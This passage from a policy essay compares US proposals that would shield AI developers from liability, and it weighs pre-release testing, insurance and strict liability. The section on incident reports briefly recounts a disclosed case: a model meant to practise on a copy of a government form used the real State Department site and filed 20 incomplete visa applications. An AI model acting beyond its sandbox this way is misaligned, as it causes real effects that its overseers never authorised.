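| Ball's private certification | Meet the standards of a licensed private body, which audits it yearly | Tort claims over other people's misuse of its models | A 2025 proposal |
| California's SB 813 | Get a certificate from a private body that the state has approved | Claims for personal injury and property damage | Stalled in a Senate committee in 2025 |
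| RISE Act (federal) | Publish documents on how the model works and where it fails | Civil claims over the model's errors when professionals use it to serve clients | Introduced in June 2025; Congress has not passed it |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Claims over critical harms, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly | Still in committee in late March 2026 |
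| White House recommendation | Report cybersecurity incidents voluntarily and in good faith | No private claims, only action by federal regulators | A recommendation to agencies in November 2026 |

Under Ball's certification proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to certify developers, who could choose among them or choose not to take part. A certified developer would lose its protection from liability if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The proposal would not change civil rights or consumer protection law, and people could still sue over harm from a company's own use of a model.

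The plan would do little to slow development. The private bodies would certify companies, not individual models, so a developer that produces three models a year could release two or three between audits. Developers would also have less reason to delay a model that criminals might misuse, and the victims would often have only the criminal to sue.

Developers might choose the most lenient body. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a body it finds negligent, and every developer that relied on that body would lose its protection. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a body that is lenient with its rivals. But there are only about five frontier developers, so one body might certify most of them, and the commission would hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

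Ball suggests a weaker version that would keep full protection only for smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, either the protection would end or courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. Ending the protection there would be much better for the public than full protection for harms of every size, because developers would have certainty about everyday misuse but could still be held liable for catastrophes.

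SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have put a form of private certification into California law. Its protection was broader than Ball's in that it covered injuries and property damage caused by a certified model, whether or not a user had misused it. The protection could have applied to lawsuits by a family whose relative died after bad advice from a chatbot, or by the victims of an agent that went wrong on its own.

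The RISE Act, a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, covers cases in which a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other professional relies on AI. Developers would be immune from liability, except for recklessness or fraud, if they published documents about their models and kept them up to date. The client could still sue the professional. But a doctor who reasonably trusted a model that had usually been right may not have been negligent, and the patient could then find that no one is liable. The bill has little to do with pacing, since it concerns everyday errors and would require developers to publish documents rather than pass a test. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

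Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, offers the most protection for the least oversight. A developer relying on its own documents to qualify would have to publish them before releasing the model, according to PPC Land. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

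Under SB 3444, the developer would write its own safety protocol and nobody would have to approve it, so the bill wouldn't delay a release. Contrary to the usual reasoning, it would also give developers more protection from liability when the harm is larger. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, they could all sue, but if it injured 100, none of them could unless the developer had been reckless. Ball's weaker version, by contrast, removes protection as the harm grows.

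Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would also require a published safety plan but would make developers liable when their models injure children or cause them severe emotional distress. Illinois then enacted SB 315, its audit law, in July.

OpenAI's position seems to have shifted by June, when its federal blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors". Khan points out that the blueprint doesn't say whether obeying the proposed rules would protect a developer or only serve as evidence of care. Opposing blanket protection still leaves room for a good deal of partial protection. The blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress did that before federal testers had working methods, neither set of rules would be in operation for a time.

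### The White House and incident reports

In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, connects this demand with an unusual disclosure by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

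On 12 November, the task force tried a gentler approach. It urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cybersecurity problems, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a CSIS newsletter. Accounts differ on which companies the plan was meant for. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) cites an unnamed official and presents the plan as an incentive for AI developers. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions legal protection only for critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. It is therefore unclear whether the plan would help a lab whose model hacked a bank, or only the bank.

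None of these accounts mentions private lawsuits, and a recommendation to federal agencies couldn't stop a victim from suing under state law. The plan is therefore consistent with Bessent's refusal to give the labs a liability exemption. Each agency would have to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

Protecting developers that report incidents is easier to justify than shielding those that pass a test, because the public learns something it might not have learned otherwise. For example, LawAI found it far from clear that the state safety laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. But the White House plan would do little to reassure a developer that fears lawsuits more than fines, since plaintiffs could use the developer's report against it.

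Aviation law offers a way to address that fear without taking away anyone's right to sue. Lawyers in a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but families can still sue the airline and prove their case from other evidence. Congress could treat AI incident reports similarly. Victims would need access to the developer's underlying records, or developers could use the rule to hide those records. The protection should also cover only the report, because if it covered the incident itself, a careless developer could escape liability by reporting it quickly.

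### The economic case for using both

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson made the best-known economic argument for using both tools in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They studied companies that don't know how much care a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, this uncertainty can make a company take too little care or too much. A safety regulation can correct the problem of too little care by requiring a minimum. When regulators combine that minimum with liability, they should generally set it below the level of care that is best for society.

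An invented example shows how this can happen. A developer is choosing how much extra testing to do and has to guess how a jury would react. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Extra testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of a negligence verdict if harm occurs | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| One month | 60 | 300 | 360 | 40% | 180 |
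| Two months | 120 | 200 | 320 | 25% | 170 |
| Three months | 180 | 180 | 360 | 20% | 216 |

Two months of testing is best for society. Under liability alone, the developer does no extra testing, because that has the lowest expected cost, $160 million. If the law requires one month and bars lawsuits afterwards, the developer does exactly one month. If the law requires one month but still allows lawsuits, the developer does two months, its cheapest remaining choice, so the agency gets the best result by requiring only one month.

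An agency could also require two months of testing, if it knew that two months was the right length. When approval and liability are combined, the agency doesn't have to know. It only has to set a minimum that rules out the worst choices, and the developer's fear of paying damages closes some of the remaining gap. The result depends on the numbers, though. A developer that is very afraid of juries might test for three months under liability alone, and a required minimum would not shorten that.

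Shavell reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Some companies can't pay for the harm they might do, or expect to escape a lawsuit, so regulation has to set a minimum level of safety. Others are unusually dangerous but can pay, and liability gives them a reason to do more than the minimum.

Combining approval with liability gives developers another reason to follow safety rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that breaks one risks damages as well as a fine. This helps most with rules that officials find hard to check, such as limits on internal use.

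Combining approval and liability still burdens careful developers, who pay for the test, wait for the result and may then lose a lawsuit over a danger that neither they nor the agency could have found. If developers already expected to pay for all the harm they caused and could afford to, a checkpoint would mostly add delay. The case for using both tools is strong for frontier AI because developers don't expect to pay for all of the largest harms and couldn't afford to.

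### A checkpoint without a shield

The simplest combination is a required test followed by ordinary liability. The United States handles cars this way. They must meet federal safety standards, but under the 1966 law that authorizes the standards, complying with them doesn't exempt anyone from liability at common law.

That sentence did not save the claim in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court barred the claim because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict for the driver would have taken that choice away. An AI law should therefore explicitly allow people to sue even over a design that the agency chose to permit. Anthropic says its leaked draft preserved the states' common law on liability, but a general statement of that kind might not be enough to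 protect such suits.

Combining approval with liability slows developers at least as much as the checkpoint alone, and more when they know about a danger that the test missed. Developers pay for part of the harm from false approvals, which gives them a reason to keep looking for dangers after they pass. False blocks do as much harm as they would under any checkpoint, and the fear of lawsuits may lead to some excessive testing. Letting juries hear about the approval without being bound by it would slightly reduce that excess.

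Combining approval and liability also resists regulatory capture better than either a liability shield or an agency alone. A company that persuades officials to approve a dangerous model still has to face juries in many states. The weak point is the legislature, which can later shield companies from liability, as Congress did for gun manufacturers.

### Proof of insurance before release

A law could also require a developer to show, before releasing a model, that it can pay for harm the model causes. The US already combines approval with proof of funds for commercial rocket launches. A launch company needs a license from the FAA, which reviews the danger to the public. The company must also have insurance or other funds to cover the largest loss that the agency considers reasonably likely, up to $500 million for injuries and damage to third parties. Third parties can still sue, and the government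 promises to ask Congress for money to cover claims above the insured amount, up to a limit.

For AI, this design would help when a dangerous system is mistakenly approved, because victims who won their claims could collect damages. It works only if approval doesn't bar those claims, since an insurer that will never have to pay has no reason to inspect the developer.

The effect on pace depends almost entirely on how much coverage developers must have. A requirement near the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly had would barely change a large lab's decisions, while one far above what insurers will sell would act as a ban for any lab that couldn't cover the amount itself. A legislature could start near the amount insurers currently sell and raise it on a fixed schedule, which would give them time to develop the market. Developers with enough assets could put up their own money instead of buying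 insurance.

Insurers would provide a useful second opinion, because lobbying won't change what they expect to pay. But they tend to be too cautious, and a developer they turn down can't appeal to voters or a court. The rule could also favor established companies, because a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can put up its own money, while a startup with an equally safe model can't. Basing the required amount on the model's danger rather than the company's size would help only if someone could estimate that danger.

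### Strict liability after the test

The strictest combination would make a developer pay for any harm caused by an approved model, however careful the developer had been. Approval would allow the developer to release the model but would not affect the damages.

Combining approval with strict liability has an advantage over negligence because juries would no longer have to decide whether the developer should have done another test, so hindsight couldn't lead them to find a careful company careless. The agency would judge precautions before release, and the court would only have to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much the victim lost. Courts would still make mistakes about both, and causation would remain hard to prove when a criminal had used the model.

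Developers would also have more reason to act on what they know. In the example of the danger that testers missed, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would save $200 million by spending $80 million on the fix. It would drop a model if the remaining harm exceeded its profit. Of the three designs, this one puts the strongest restraint on developers that can pay for the harm, and the checkpoint restrains those that can't.

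Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is stronger here, because a developer might not release a model that passed the test if most of its benefits would go to other people. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the ARCH Act does, would avoid most of this problem. Negligence would still govern everyday harms, and approval would count as evidence of care.

Companies would fight hard to weaken a law that combined approval with liability, probably by asking for a cap on damages in return for accepting the pre-deployment test. The Price-Anderson Act made roughly that trade for nuclear power. If the cap were set at an amount developers could pay, victims would receive little less than they would if the developer went bankrupt. A much lower cap would bring back most of the problems of letting approval shield developers from liability.
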